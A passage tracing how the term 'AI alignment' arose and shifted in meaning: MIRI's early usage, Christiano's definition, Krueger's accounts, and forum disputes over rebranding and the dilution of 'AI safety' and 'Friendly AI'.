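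Krueger is roughly right about "AI alignment" but wrong if he also means "value alignment". The later change he describes also began earlier than he says. MIRI was writing about operators in 2016, AI researchers were talking about the user's values by January 2017, and Christiano published his definition in 2018, all before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. People who worried about existential risk had already broadened the word to cover any machine with a user. The developers of language models then applied it to weaker systems that were already on sale.

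People also differ in how they remember the phrase being used before language models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who says they were around at the time, recalls that most people took "AI alignment" to mean *moral* alignment, and would have considered getting a machine to follow its maker's instructions ordinary capabilities work. Krueger remembers the phrase referring to a technical problem about delegation. Each may be describing only the people they talked to.

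### Was it a rebranding?

In a forum thread from around 2023, one participant called "AI alignment" a rebranding of the existential safety community. By this account, the community had called its work "AI safety" but needed a new name after that one gained some mainstream acceptance and came to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Another participant also had the impression that "AI alignment" meant existential safety at first, but didn't think there had been a rebranding.

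The dates don't fit the first version well, at least for MIRI. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger says that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain respectability by covering more ordinary dangers. MIRI's drafts had already replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" by November 2014, when the dilution of "AI safety" had hardly begun, so MIRI can't have been reacting to it.

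Dilution may still explain why other people took up "alignment" later. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in the same post, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk. He added that "AI Alignment" was now more popular and "more specific to x-safety" (existential safety). A few years later, a researcher told him that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

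Some people now regret the change from "Friendly AI" to "alignment". In the replies to *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, one reader calls it a mistake that led the field towards small, local solutions, because aligning some AI with somebody's goal is a much lesser aim than creating a superintelligence that is good for everyone. Another agrees that "alignment" has this weakness and says they tried to resist the dilution of the term, which was "pretty hopeless given the incentives". But they doubt that "Friendly" would have fared better, since people would have confused it with the everyday word or diluted it on purpose.
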